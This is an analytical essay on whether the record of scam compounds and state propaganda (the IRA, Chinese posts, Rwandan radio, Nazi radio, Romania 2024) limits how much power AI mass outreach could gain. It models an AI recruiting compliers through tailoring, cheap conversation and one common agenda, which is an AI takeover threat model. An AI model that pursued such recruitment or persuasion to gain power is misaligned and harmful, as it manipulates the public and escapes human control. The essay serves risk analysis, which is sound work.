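# Whether human-run mass scams and propaganda bound what AI outreach could achieve

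## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

Mass outreach means contacting very large numbers of people to get some of them to believe, pay for or do something. Fraud gangs and state propaganda offices have long used human workers to do this. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write the same messages and carry on the conversations that follow. This raises the question of whether an AI system, acting for itself or for somebody else, could gain serious power simply by approaching enough people.

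The worry is that an AI could contact so many people that even a tiny success rate would gain it many helpers. If only 1 person in 100,000 complies, meaning they do what the AI asks rather than just read or reply to its message, an AI that talks to 100 million people gains 1,000 compliers. A thousand people willing to open bank accounts, carry parcels, copy files or vouch for a stranger begin to look like an organisation.

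Sceptics can answer from history. Scam compounds, the guarded sites where workers (many of them victims of trafficking) run online fraud in shifts, already write to enormous numbers of strangers. So do the units that governments pay to post under false names. They find compliers, and no government has fallen to them. Written out, the counterargument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human operations already reach millions of people.
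2. Some of those people comply.
3. None of these operations has gained decisive power by that contact alone.
4. Outreach by an AI resembles theirs in the respects that matter.
5. So outreach by an AI will not gain decisive power either.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The third is a claim about history, and whether it is true depends on what counts as decisive power. The argument depends most on the fourth, because everyone agrees that an AI differs from human fraudsters in some ways, and the dispute is over whether those differences matter.

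Decisive power means control over a state, or over society at large, that rivals cannot reverse. A fraud ring that grows rich has money, and if it pays the police of a border town to look away, it also has local influence. A propaganda unit that sets two groups of citizens arguing for a week has caused disruption. None of these amounts to decisive power, though any of them might help somebody get it, since money can be used to hire people and a country in turmoil is easier to seize. So if past operations stopped at money, we still don't know whether the people running them could have gone further, or wanted to.

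The argument is also limited to cold contact, meaning an unrequested approach by a stranger. Scams and covert propaganda mostly begin that way, but much of the contact between people and AI systems does not.

### Four factors

It helps to break the gain from outreach into parts:

*gain = people reached × share worked in full × share who comply × what each complier adds to the common aim*

An operation works a person in full when it continues the conversation until it makes the request, however many messages that takes. The compliance rate is the share of those people who comply, so the example's 1 in 100,000 combines two rates. The operation might work 1 person in 100 in full, with 1 in 1,000 of those complying, or it might work 1 in 10,000 in full, with 1 in 10 of those complying. In both cases, 1,000 of 100 million people comply, and an outsider who saw only those totals could not tell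 the two cases apart.

The two cases differ greatly once conversation becomes cheap. If the operator could hold full conversations with all 100 million people at an unchanged rate of compliance, the first case would yield 100,000 compliers and the second 10 million. The rate would probably fall, because an operation that can hold only a few conversations will choose the people most likely to comply, and the rest of the list should be harder to persuade. How steeply it would fall is an empirical question that the number of compliers alone cannot answer.

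The last factor, the value of each complier, can vary widely. A thousand strangers who each send $500 have provided $500,000, which achieves nothing more unless somebody uses it. A thousand people who each perform one step of a plan may be worth much more, and a single complier who runs a ministry may be worth more than all of them. The value can also be negative, if a complier has second thoughts and goes to the police. The product also leaves out the people who refuse, 99,999,000 of them in the example. If 1 in 10,000 of them reported the approach, the authorities would have about 10,000 reports, ten for every complier.

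Defenders of the worry have three replies to the counterargument, each about a different factor. The first is that AI removes the labour limit, the cap on outreach set by the number and cost of people able to hold the conversations. This would raise the share of people contacted who get a full conversation. The second is that AI allows tailoring, which means fitting a message to its recipient using data held beforehand or replies during the conversation. This would raise the share who comply. The third is that an AI could direct everyone who complies towards one goal, which would raise what each of them adds. None of the three replies depends on reaching more people than human operations already do.

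### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who accept the conclusion may treat it as a bound, meaning that the human record sets an upper limit on what AI outreach could achieve. They may instead treat it as a starting estimate, meaning that AI outreach will probably fail as human outreach has, unless evidence about AI outreach changes the estimate. Or they may make no forecast and only demand that anyone who expects a different result from AI name the difference that would produce it.

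A bound asks a lot of the evidence. Premise 3 tells us that the product has so far come out below the level that decisive power requires. It does not tell us how far below. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI raised each of the last three factors tenfold. The product would rise a thousandfold. To rule out success, the sceptic would have to show either that the best human operation fell short by more than a factor of a thousand, or that something stops the factors from rising that much. Premises 1 to 3 supply neither. (The sum also assumes that power grows in step with the product, which is doubtful. A conspiracy might need some minimum number of people in the right posts and be worth nothing below it.)

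The starting estimate requires much less. Human operations only have to be similar enough to AI outreach for their failures to count as evidence, and the estimate can still hold if there are real but small differences. How much weight the failures deserve depends on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used as a guide to a new one.

The argument is hard to refuse as a demand to say how AI outreach differs from human-run campaigns, and the three replies are attempts to meet it. A reply has to specify which factor the difference changes and by how much, and support this with evidence. "AI is smarter" names a difference but specifies neither the factor nor the size of the change.

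### Where the sceptical case comes from

The argument from scams and propaganda appears to have no standard published statement, so the five steps above combine parts from different sources. Some people in debates about AI takeover make a blunt, general version of the argument, that if people could already do something and have not gained power by doing it, an AI would not gain power that way either. The more careful parts come from writers on persuasion and on elections, most of whom were asking a somewhat different question.

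*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay Beth Barnes wrote in the period of GPT-3, is the fullest treatment of persuasion by strangers. It draws heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. Barnes finds no clear examples of easy, scalable ways to influence people. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have small effects if it has any, and only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. However, a review Barnes consulted found that propaganda and misinformation shifted vote share by around one or two percentage points, usually from small doses such as a few minutes of television a week. The CIA's MKUltra experiments in extreme manipulation had little success, though Barnes suspects that the agency ran them badly.

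Barnes adds an evolutionary argument to this record. Our ancestors could gain by manipulating others and lose by being manipulated, so selection should have favoured both skill at manipulation and resistance to it. If a short conversation with an untrusted party could easily change what we do in important matters, others would have exploited this weakness long ago, and our ancestors would have evolved some defence. We should therefore expect few such weaknesses to remain. The argument applies only to short interactions, with parties the listener does not trust, about actions that matter. Cold contact by a scammer or a propagandist usually meets all three conditions.

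The evolutionary argument is a good reason to expect a low rate of compliance, but the worry is already based on a low rate. At 1 in 100,000, nearly everyone resists, as the argument predicts. Scam victims show that selection did not make resistance universal. The argument is stronger against the idea that a sufficiently clever talker could raise the rate to 1 in 10. But it is still incomplete, because our ancestors never faced a manipulator who could try one approach on a million people, keep what worked and try again.

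The experimental literature is consistent with Barnes. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a survey of studies mostly of humans influencing humans, concludes that it is difficult to get compliance reliably over short periods. One well-known technique, making a small request and then a larger one, explains on average only 2 to 3% of the variation in compliance across several meta-analyses. The opposite technique is to make an excessive request and then retreat to a modest one. In a direct replication, it raised the share of people who agreed from 34% to 51%, but a meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect on what people went on to do. Many agreed but did not follow through, so counting everyone who agreed would overstate how many complied. The survey also reports large effects in some social settings. Across 21 versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience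 experiments, 43.6% of participants obeyed an authority who told them to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks. Those participants had volunteered and were in a laboratory, unlike people who receive an unsolicited message.

These results are hard to apply to the worry. At the rate in the example, an experiment with 10,000 participants would find an average of 0.1 compliers, so we can learn almost nothing about people this rare from research that measures the average person. Election results have the same limitation. A shift of one percentage point among 100 million voters is a million changed votes, a thousand times as many people as the AI in the example recruits. An operation could therefore fail completely to shift an election and still recruit a thousand people.

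This matters for the writers who come closest to asserting premise 4. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* holds that generative AI gives those who spread disinformation "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", which is a claim of relevant similarity about propaganda. But cost determines the share of people whom a human operation can afford to work in full, so a defender of the labour reply can accept the quoted statement and draw the opposite conclusion. Which of them is right depends on whether labour limited the human operations. *Generative AI and elections*, from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, gives more detailed reasons, drawing on a review of the 2024 elections. It argues that mass persuasion is difficult, that the intended audience is hard to reach, and that AI-driven microtargeting, which fits political messages to narrow groups,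 has limited effect. In terms of the product, these are doubts about reach and about the share who comply. They concern election outcomes and do not address the value of a small number of recruits.

Another sceptical argument is that society pushes back. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a conversation in which the author's friend compared the contest for power to an efficient market. If there were an easy way to take power, the friend argued, someone would have used it, and people, unlike software, adapt to an attack while it is happening. This offers a reason for premise 4 that the record alone does not, because it suggests that success itself would trigger resistance, whoever the operator was.

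### Where the replies come from

That essay disagrees with the friend. It argues that power can be taken, since Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took it, and that an AI could back many ambitious people and give more support to those who made progress. This only partly answers the argument from scams. None of the three men rose by writing to strangers, and the essay concedes that religions find converts hard to win and have grown largely by birth, conquest and official adoption. The example does show how much the fourth factor can vary, since a follower who ends up ruling a country is worth more than any number who post a leaflet.

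The labour and tailoring replies both appear in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*. The essay contrasts phishing with phone calls in which a person impersonates someone else. Phishing is cheap because software sends it, but it works much less well than the calls, which succeed surprisingly often. The essay then describes a hypothetical program that is nearly as good as the human caller, much cheaper, and able to multiply as it acquires computing power. Such a program would escape the trade-off between reaching many people and persuading them effectively. On tailoring, the essay argues that some methods of persuasion succeed only after long refinement on similar targets, and that an AI could learn from millions of conversations, which a human persuader never has the data or the time to do. Barnes calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay people to hold 30 million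 ten-minute chats with an AI in training.

These arguments are about what could happen, and their sources are cautious about how large the effect would be. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that persuasion tools are unlikely to improve massively or all at once, and that defences will probably improve too. It describes a tool that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed as a big deal. In the example, such a tool would raise the number of people who comply from 1,000 to 1,300. Barnes estimated a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would arrive at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and called such numbers "very made-up". Barnes also set a demanding standard for such persuasion. About half of the people who talked to the AI after being warned that it might lie to them would have to trust it above other sources for the next few days.

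The reply that appeals to a single agenda has less published support. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, could bring together people who would otherwise never have worked with each other. The commenter thinks five people with different skills who all trusted the same intermediary would be formidable. This is a hunch, but it identifies the right factor.

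Some of the strongest claims about AI persuasion concern AIs that people already know. Barnes thinks that the bottleneck on human persuasion is time for personal interaction, and that an AI companion or assistant might come to influence someone as an opinionated spouse does. A comment on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* expects an AI to gain influence mainly by earning decision-makers' trust through useful work and by controlling the information they see. There are early signs that people act on an assistant's words. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI systems, found users who had gone to an AI for help and appeared to send personal messages exactly as it had drafted them. Scams and covert propaganda rely on cold contact, so even if their record set a bound, it would not cover influence by an AI that people already know and turn to for help.

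## What have mass scams won for the people who run them?

Fraud is a good first test of the counterargument because compliance leaves evidence. People who do what a scammer asks send money, and investigators can try to add it up.

### How large the business is

In July 2026 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. Most of this was investment fraud, according to The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026). UNODC found people from at least 80 countries and territories working in scam compounds. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) adds that job advertisements linked to the industry have sought speakers of languages including German, Polish, Dutch and Swedish.

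Some press accounts said losses had at least tripled since 2023, when UNODC's estimate was $18 billion to $38 billion. The ranges do not quite support that, since the bottom of the new range is only 2.3 times the top of the old one. The old estimate also covered fewer countries. Fortune (2024) described it as losses from scams on victims in East and Southeast Asia, which leaves out Australia and New Zealand. But those two countries have only about 33 million people, who would have had to lose about $1,500 per person in a year to explain even the smallest possible gap between the estimates. Unless UNODC changed its method, the growth is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

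The estimate of victims' losses doesn't match the compounds' income, because some of the region's losses went to fraudsters elsewhere and the estimate leaves out money the compounds take from Americans and Europeans. UNODC said in April 2025 that hundreds of large operations were making tens of billions of dollars a year in profit, as reported in The Star's *UN sounds alarm on scam expansion* (2025). That figure is a better guide to what the bosses can spend.

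Estimates of the workforce are based more on informed judgement than on counting. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited "credible sources" for at least 120,000 people who might be trapped in scam operations in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia. TRT World's *More than 200,000 people trafficked into Southeast Asia scam centres* reported that a Cambodian police spokesman asked where the number for his country had come from. In July 2026 the UN migration agency put the workforce in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos at up to 300,000, with trafficked people in the tens of thousands, according to The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026). The agency gave no method either. Myanmar's government claims to have sent home 70,000 foreigners who had worked in scam centres (New Lines Institute, 2026), which provides a partial check. That government has reasons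 to look tough, but if its claim is even roughly right, a regional total in the low hundreds of thousands is plausible. The share of workers held against their will is much less certain.

The usual figure for global fraud losses is $442 billion. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, used it cautiously in its threat assessment of March 2026, attributing it to "one estimate" and warning that many victims never report their losses (quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*). In a statement on a fraud summit the same month, INTERPOL (2026) named the source as the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), which had published the figure in October 2025 with Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. The Next Web's *The scam economy is now bigger than Denmark’s GDP* counts this estimate twice by presenting GASA's survey as corroboration of INTERPOL's figure.

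The loss estimate in GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2025) is rough. It comes from a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets, who reported their own losses. In New Zealand, for example, the respondents were 1,000 members of an online panel who answered a 15-minute questionnaire. Samples of that size measure rare, very large losses poorly. If one respondent in 1,000 reports losing $1 million, the average loss rises by $1,000 per adult. In a country of 50 million adults, this would add $50 billion to the national estimate, unless the analysts trimmed such answers.

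The period is also wrong. GASA's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) came out in early October and its respondents described the 12 months before that, so the total cannot cover all of 2025. A year earlier, GASA's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai Unveil 2024 Global State of Scams Report* (2024) put global losses at $1.03 trillion. Losses are unlikely to have halved in a year when police agencies were describing rapid growth, so changes in measurement probably explain much of the fall. *Measuring What Matters* describes the new method GASA has since adopted. The survey also covers shopping scams, the most common type, many of which have nothing to do with compounds. The $442 billion figure supports little more than the claim that losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

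Premises 1 and 2 do not need a precise total. In GASA's survey, about seven in ten adults had encountered a scam in the past year, and 23% had lost money to one. The 23% covers losses to any scammer over a whole year, so it can't be compared directly with the 1 in 100,000 in the earlier example. The success rate of a single approach must be far lower than 23%, because 13% of respondents said they met a scam at least once a day, and a person who paid once may have ignored hundreds of other approaches. Scammers still plainly reach millions of people, and many of those people pay.

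### What the money bought

UNODC calls corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region, according to The Straits Times' *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific*. This could mean officials take bribes to leave a business alone, or the business has come to control the officials. The best-documented cases range between the two.

The scam compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand stand on land that armed groups already held. Monitors cited by DW say the country's civil war made it easy for scammers to set up inside fortified sites, and UNODC identifies Chinese syndicates as the main organisers of the trade. In May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Karen National Army, a militia that controls part of this border, accusing it of leasing land to scam operators, selling them electricity and guarding their compounds. On this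 account, the scammers bought protection from a militia that already had weapons and territory, and the militia kept its power over the area.

In Kokang, on Myanmar's border with China, a few families ran the local administration and its militia, and also ran or sheltered scam compounds in the town of Laukkaing. No other scam operators seem to have come closer to governing territory. But Myanmar's army had installed the families in 2009, well before the scam boom, so scam money mostly enriched people who already held power. In October 2023 a rival armed group and its allies attacked, promising among other things to end the scams. China, many of whose citizens had been victims, did little to stop the attack. The families lost Laukkaing within about three months, and Chinese courts have since sentenced some of their members to death.

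The alleged ties reached higher in Cambodia, where Chen Zhi, founder of the conglomerate Prince Holding Group, had been an official adviser to the prime minister. In October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on him and his group, accusing them of running compounds where workers who had been promised jobs were held by force. US prosecutors charged Chen and moved to confiscate bitcoin worth about $15 billion at the time. The group denied wrongdoing. Cambodia later arrested Chen and extradited him to China. Police in Tokyo arrested Hu Shi, allegedly one of the group's top executives, who according to AsiaNews (2026) had been seeking permanent residency in Japan.

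If the accusations are true, scam money helped Chen buy a place close to the head of a national government. That goes beyond local protection and may amount to the capture of some officials. But Chen did not control the Cambodian state, which handed him over once foreign pressure had made him a liability. It is also unclear how much of the money in such circles came from scams. Loughlin (2025) describes how anti-corruption campaigns and capital controls in China pushed grey and speculative money abroad from 2012.

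In the Philippines, a person tied to a scam compound held elected office. Alice Guo became mayor of Bamban, north of Manila, in 2022. In March 2024 police raided a compound behind the town hall, on land owned by a company in which she had held shares, and found hundreds of workers there. A Senate inquiry questioned whether she was Filipino. She fled the country, Indonesian police arrested her, and in November 2025 a Philippine court sentenced her to life in prison for human trafficking. This was capture of a public office, but only a small-town mayoralty. The scandal helped turn the national government against the offshore gambling industry, which had provided cover for such compounds, and the president banned the industry.

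This list includes only cases that came to light, so it probably understates what scam money has bought. Protection that still works doesn't end in a trial or a sanctions notice. Secret control of a district or a ministry is quite possible, but secret and irreversible control of a whole country is less plausible because so many people would have reason to notice it.

### Why victims do not become a following

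In all of these cases, the scammers bought their influence with their victims' money. The influence did not come from the victims' loyalty, and the victims had no further part in it. This follows from the way fraud works.

A scammer deals with each victim separately. Ten thousand people may be paying the same gang without knowing about each other, so they cannot act together. The gang takes their savings, makes no use of their jobs, skills or friends, and drops them when the money runs out. The victims have also paid under a false belief about where the money was going. Members of a political movement will keep doing favours for it because they want it to succeed, whereas a scam victim who learns the truth wants the scammer in prison. Each victim therefore provides money once, and may later become a witness against the gang.

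Fraudsters sometimes get work from victims as well as payments, by persuading them to pass on money taken from other victims. We can learn little from the record of ordinary scams about how well an operator would do if getting work from victims were the main purpose.

The compounds' own workers are a stranger exception. Many of them first met the syndicates through mass outreach, in the form of fake advertisements that promised well-paid jobs to educated English speakers. These messages to strangers helped the syndicates assemble a very large workforce that carries out a common task, in shifts and with divided roles. But the advertisements only had to get people to the compounds, where guards and threats keep many of them working. The workforce is therefore poor evidence that messages alone can hold thousands of strangers to a plan.

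The syndicates are not a single operator either, although they are less separate than they were. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's regional representative, compares their model to corporate franchising, with specialised departments for laundering money, trafficking people and harvesting data, all connected in one network. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime and justice research institute, also describes syndicates that sell fraud tools as a service. Shared suppliers make each gang more capable but do not give the gangs a common aim. The bosses' most obvious shared interest is being left alone, which might lead them to bribe the same officials but gives them little reason to replace the government.

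### Displaced but not dismantled

Governments cracked down hard on the industry in 2025 and 2026. Thailand, China and other countries raided industrial-sized scam centres in the border regions of Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia. The sanctions on Prince Group also came in this period, and Cambodia extradited several alleged bosses to China. INTERPOL ran operations across several continents. One of them, HAECHI VI, recovered $439 million, about half of one per cent of UNODC's lower estimate for a single year's losses in the region.

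UNODC judges that recent pressure has displaced the scam operations without dismantling them. Seong Jae Shin, a UNODC analyst, said in Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026) that the raided centres "were destroyed, but none of the operations stopped". Some moved into villas, where the Cambodian authorities find them much harder to catch. Others left Myanmar and Laos for East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa. UNODC had described the same pattern of adaptation in April 2025, before most of the recent measures. Part of the difficulty is that the leaders hide behind intermediaries and shell companies, as INTERPOL (2026) notes in its summary of the threat assessment.

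The gangs survive by abandoning their compounds for rows of villas or for other continents. Moving lets them escape a government but gives them no control over it. Their resilience is therefore not a kind of power, even though the states of the region have been unable to reverse the industry's growth.

The crackdowns are mixed evidence for the argument, made in the earlier discussion of takeover, that success would itself provoke resistance. Resistance came when the fraud industry was already taking tens of billions of dollars a year, and it has not shut the industry down. It has fallen hardest on people with a visible political position. The Kokang families, Chen and Guo had all entered government or become close to it, and all have lost their positions since October 2023, while less conspicuous operators moved and continued working. Four or five prominent cases are too few to establish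 a rule, but they suggest that scam money is safer when nobody uses it to pursue political power.

### How much of premise 3 survives

For fraud, premise 3 is true as stated. No scam operation is known to have taken control of a state in a way its rivals could not reverse, and the furthest any got was a district, a town hall and the circle around a prime minister. The stronger claim that scammers win only money is false.

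The scam operators' failure to seize power may tell us little about what AI outreach could achieve. Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* (2026) describes the operations as criminal business models. Such a business needs a weak or bribable government and already has several to choose from, so it has had little reason to attempt a coup.

UNODC values Southeast Asia's markets for methamphetamine, ketamine and heroin at $75 billion to $109.7 billion a year, close to its estimate of scam losses. Drug traffickers don't earn that money by persuading strangers in bulk, but like scam operators, they have bought police, politicians and militias without securing irreversible control of a state in the region. Whatever stops criminals from turning money into decisive power therefore seems to apply however they earned it. It would also apply to an AI that collected payments and hoped to buy its way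 to power. We can infer much less about an AI that asked the people who complied for something other than payment.

Some people who run scams do want political power. INTERPOL reports that terrorist groups in parts of Africa use fraud, especially cryptocurrency scams, to raise funds. The sceptic can point out that these groups have both the motive and the method, yet scams have not brought them decisive power either. But the groups use fraud to fund a war they fight by other means, and their victims, like a syndicate's, are not their followers. A fairer test of the sceptic's argument would be an operator that contacts millions of people to change what they believe or do, such as a government propaganda unit.

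## Has mass propaganda ever delivered power?

Influence operations are organised, usually covert campaigns to change what a public believes or does. The one researchers have studied most closely was run by the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation with close links to the government. During the 2016 US presidential election, IRA staff posed as Americans on social media. Researchers and US investigators broadly agree that the IRA wanted to help Donald Trump and deepen political divisions.

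### Russian posts and American votes

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied 1,496 US Twitter users who had agreed to have their accounts linked to their survey answers. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again shortly before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected every post made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian. This let them check whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more than others did.

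About 15 respondents, 1% of the sample, accounted for 70% of the exposures to IRA posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. The typical feed contained no IRA posts. Strong Republicans, most of whom presumably planned to vote for Trump anyway, had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

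Exposure had no meaningful relationship with people's positions on eight policy issues, with how far apart they thought the candidates were, or with their votes. The researchers' model estimated the shift towards Trump at -0.18 percentage points, slightly away from him, with a 90% interval from -1.15 to 0.78. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each, and Hillary Clinton needed all three to win. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter. If 0.78% of those users, the top of that interval, had switched from Clinton to Trump in every state alike, his lead would have grown by about a third of a point. That is more than his margin in Michigan but less than half his margin in either of the other two states, so a shift of that size would not have decided the election.

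The study could still have missed a lot. Exposure was not random, so people who received many of the posts may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. The researchers knew which posts appeared in people's feeds but not which ones they read. They studied only one platform and did not cover the hacking that investigators also attributed to Russia. Eady and colleagues add that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, thereby damaging trust in the election. That would count as disruption, but it did not give Russia control over anything.

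Like the experiments on manipulation, a survey of this size can't detect a small number of recruits. Even if all 1,496 people had truthfully said they had never done the IRA a favour, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 500. The researchers roughly estimate that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one Russian post in their feeds, and 1 in 500 of those is 64,000 people.

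### Campaigners at the door

Ordinary American campaigns have also struggled to persuade voters, even though they know them much better than the IRA did, which may simply have been bad at its job. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments, most of which compared randomly chosen voters whom a campaign had contacted with similar voters it had left alone. Its best estimate was that contact by any method in the last two months before a general election persuaded about 1 in 800 of the voters reached. The most optimistic estimate was about 1 in 175, and the data were also consistent with no effect.

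They then ran nine studies with Working America, a union-backed organisation that canvasses door to door. Canvassers opened every conversation the same way and then followed either a persuasive script or an unrelated one, so the comparison included only people who had come to the door and talked. When the researchers added these studies to the earlier ones, personal contact close to a general election moved votes by 0.58 points, with a 95% interval from -0.50 to 1.66. Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain the small effect, since the same organisation moved support by about 11 points in a Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia.

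Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that voters in a general election can rely on party labels and, by the last weeks, have already heard both sides' arguments. Persuasion works better when one of these conditions is missing. In votes on ballot measures, where no party labels appear beside the choices, campaign contact moved the result by 3.2 points on average. In Ohio in 2016, canvassing in late August and early September raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by roughly six points, but the effect had vanished by election day.

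These results support the sceptic's view that a single conversation with a stranger rarely changes a settled political choice. They are less informative about other requests. Someone asking a stranger to forward a parcel doesn't have to overcome a party label or a rival campaign, so a general election may be an unusually hard test. On the other hand, forwarding a parcel takes more effort than voting for a different candidate, and it might be a crime.

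Campaigns also did better when they could experiment first. Working America ran early trials to find groups of voters who responded, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman's short brief, *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), reports that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition. The comparisons behind these later gains were not randomised, and in their full paper Kalla and Broockman warn that such exceptions might be flukes. If the gains are real, they matter for an AI operator, which could run such trials at a far greater scale.

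### Half a billion posts that avoid an argument

For years, most observers assumed that China's government posted on social media to win arguments. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, tested this with emails that a blogger had leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people. They extracted 43,757 posts that people working for the government had written while posing as ordinary citizens. Extrapolating to the whole country, they estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year.

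Almost none of the posts argued with anybody. The writers avoided controversial subjects and mostly celebrated China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime. The posts were also highly coordinated in timing and content. King and colleagues infer that the aim is to distract people from discussions or events that could lead to collective action. This fits their earlier finding that Chinese censors tolerate a great deal of criticism but suppress talk that might bring people together in person.

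The sceptic therefore can't count those 448 million posts as failed attempts at persuasion. Nor can anyone count them as successes, because the researchers inferred the posts' purpose from their content and didn't measure whether readers were distracted. The government also already had power and was using the posts, alongside censorship, to protect it, so the campaign is weak evidence of whether messages could help an outsider take power.

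### Radio with a government behind it

In Rwanda, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) began broadcasting in July 1993 and called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the genocide of 1994. Hills blocked its signal in some villages for reasons that had little to do with local politics, so Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared how many people were later charged with violence in villages with better and worse reception. He attributes about 51,000 of the roughly 509,000 people charged nationwide, or 10%, to the station. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, made no difference.

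Rwanda had around seven million inhabitants, so the broadcasts added about one perpetrator for every 140 people. That is roughly 700 times the compliance rate in the opening example, for an act far worse than copying a file. Rwanda is a clear counterexample to the argument, sometimes made, that mass messages can change opinions at the margin but cannot get anyone to act.

But the station worked alongside a government that extremists had seized in a coup after the president's assassination in April 1994. The army and state-sponsored militias organised the killing, in a country already at war with a Tutsi-led rebel force. RTLM told listeners that the new government wanted them to kill Tutsis and would not punish them for it. Many participants also hoped to take their victims' property. An anonymous stranger online can't protect people from punishment, and few would believe a stranger who promised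 to. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed perpetrators, argues that the messages mattered only within a wider setting of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate cannot disprove this, since he measured what the radio added in the circumstances of 1994. He could not observe the same broadcasts in a peaceful Rwanda.

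Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the broadcasts drew about 6,000 people into militia violence because their own villages had reception, and another 16,000 because neighbouring villages did. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the radio won over a limited number of influential local people, who then went to nearby villages and recruited others face to face. A few thousand listeners with influence in their communities could therefore do more than a much larger number without it.

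Even so, the propaganda did not give its sponsors lasting power. They had taken the government in a coup, and they lost it in July 1994 when the rebel army defeated them, although their radio station stayed on the air almost to the end.

The Nazis rose from under 3% of the German vote in 1928 to 37% in July 1932, while their opponents controlled the radio. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with better and worse access to radio. After the Weimar government introduced political news that favoured its own side, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen. Hitler took over the airwaves after becoming chancellor in January 1933, and during the campaign for that March's election, radio access increased Nazi support instead. An earlier version of the study, *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Zhuravskaya,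 Enikolopov and colleagues), reports that one month of Nazi control fully undid the damage radio had done to the party's vote.

A swing that fast shows that broadcasting can matter in an election, even though canvassing near polling day in the United States mostly does not. But Hitler got control of the radio by becoming chancellor, so radio propaganda cannot explain how he reached the office. Even with the radio, the police and the party's stormtroopers on their side, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote in March 1933. Later that month, after many Communist deputies had been arrested, parliament voted to give Hitler dictatorial powers. Eady and colleagues also cite research on his speeches between 1927 and 1933 as evidence that campaigning has small effects even in favourable conditions.

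Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped them enrol members and encouraged ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had historically been high and backfired where it had been low. Sending everyone the same message would therefore have increased compliance in some towns and reduced it in others. An operator who knew where antisemitism was low could have avoided those losses.

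### The Romanian election of 2024

Călin Georgescu's campaign in Romania is probably the closest any online campaign has come to making its candidate head of state. Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024, with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned largely on TikTok and declared no spending. On 4 December the president released intelligence documents that described payments to influencers and some 25,000 TikTok accounts promoting Georgescu, many of which had become active shortly before the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the final round.

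The investigative outlet Snoop later reported that Romania's tax authority had traced the money for one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate. The party denied meaning to help Georgescu. In September 2025 prosecutors charged him over an alleged plot against the constitutional order and described a Russian effort to manipulate the public online. He has denied wrongdoing. Charges are not court findings, but together with the tax records they suggest that more than one group paid for the wave of videos, and that some of the money may have served a purpose its donors did not intend.

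It is hard to say how much of Georgescu's vote came from the campaign, but he finished less than four points ahead of the candidate in third place, so a campaign that added four points to his vote would have decided who reached the final round. An effect of that size is close to what Kalla and Broockman found for ballot measures. A crowded first round with an independent in the lead also somewhat resembles an American primary, because party labels don't settle the choice.

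But the videos did not create the discontent he drew on. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election in May 2025, and George Simion, a nationalist who had supported him, won 41% in the first round before losing the second. Many Romanians were ready to vote against the established parties, and TikTok helped unite them behind one candidate. Georgescu also gained no power from the videos. A court stopped him within two weeks, and even if he had won the final round, the government, parliament and courts could have checked his powers as president.

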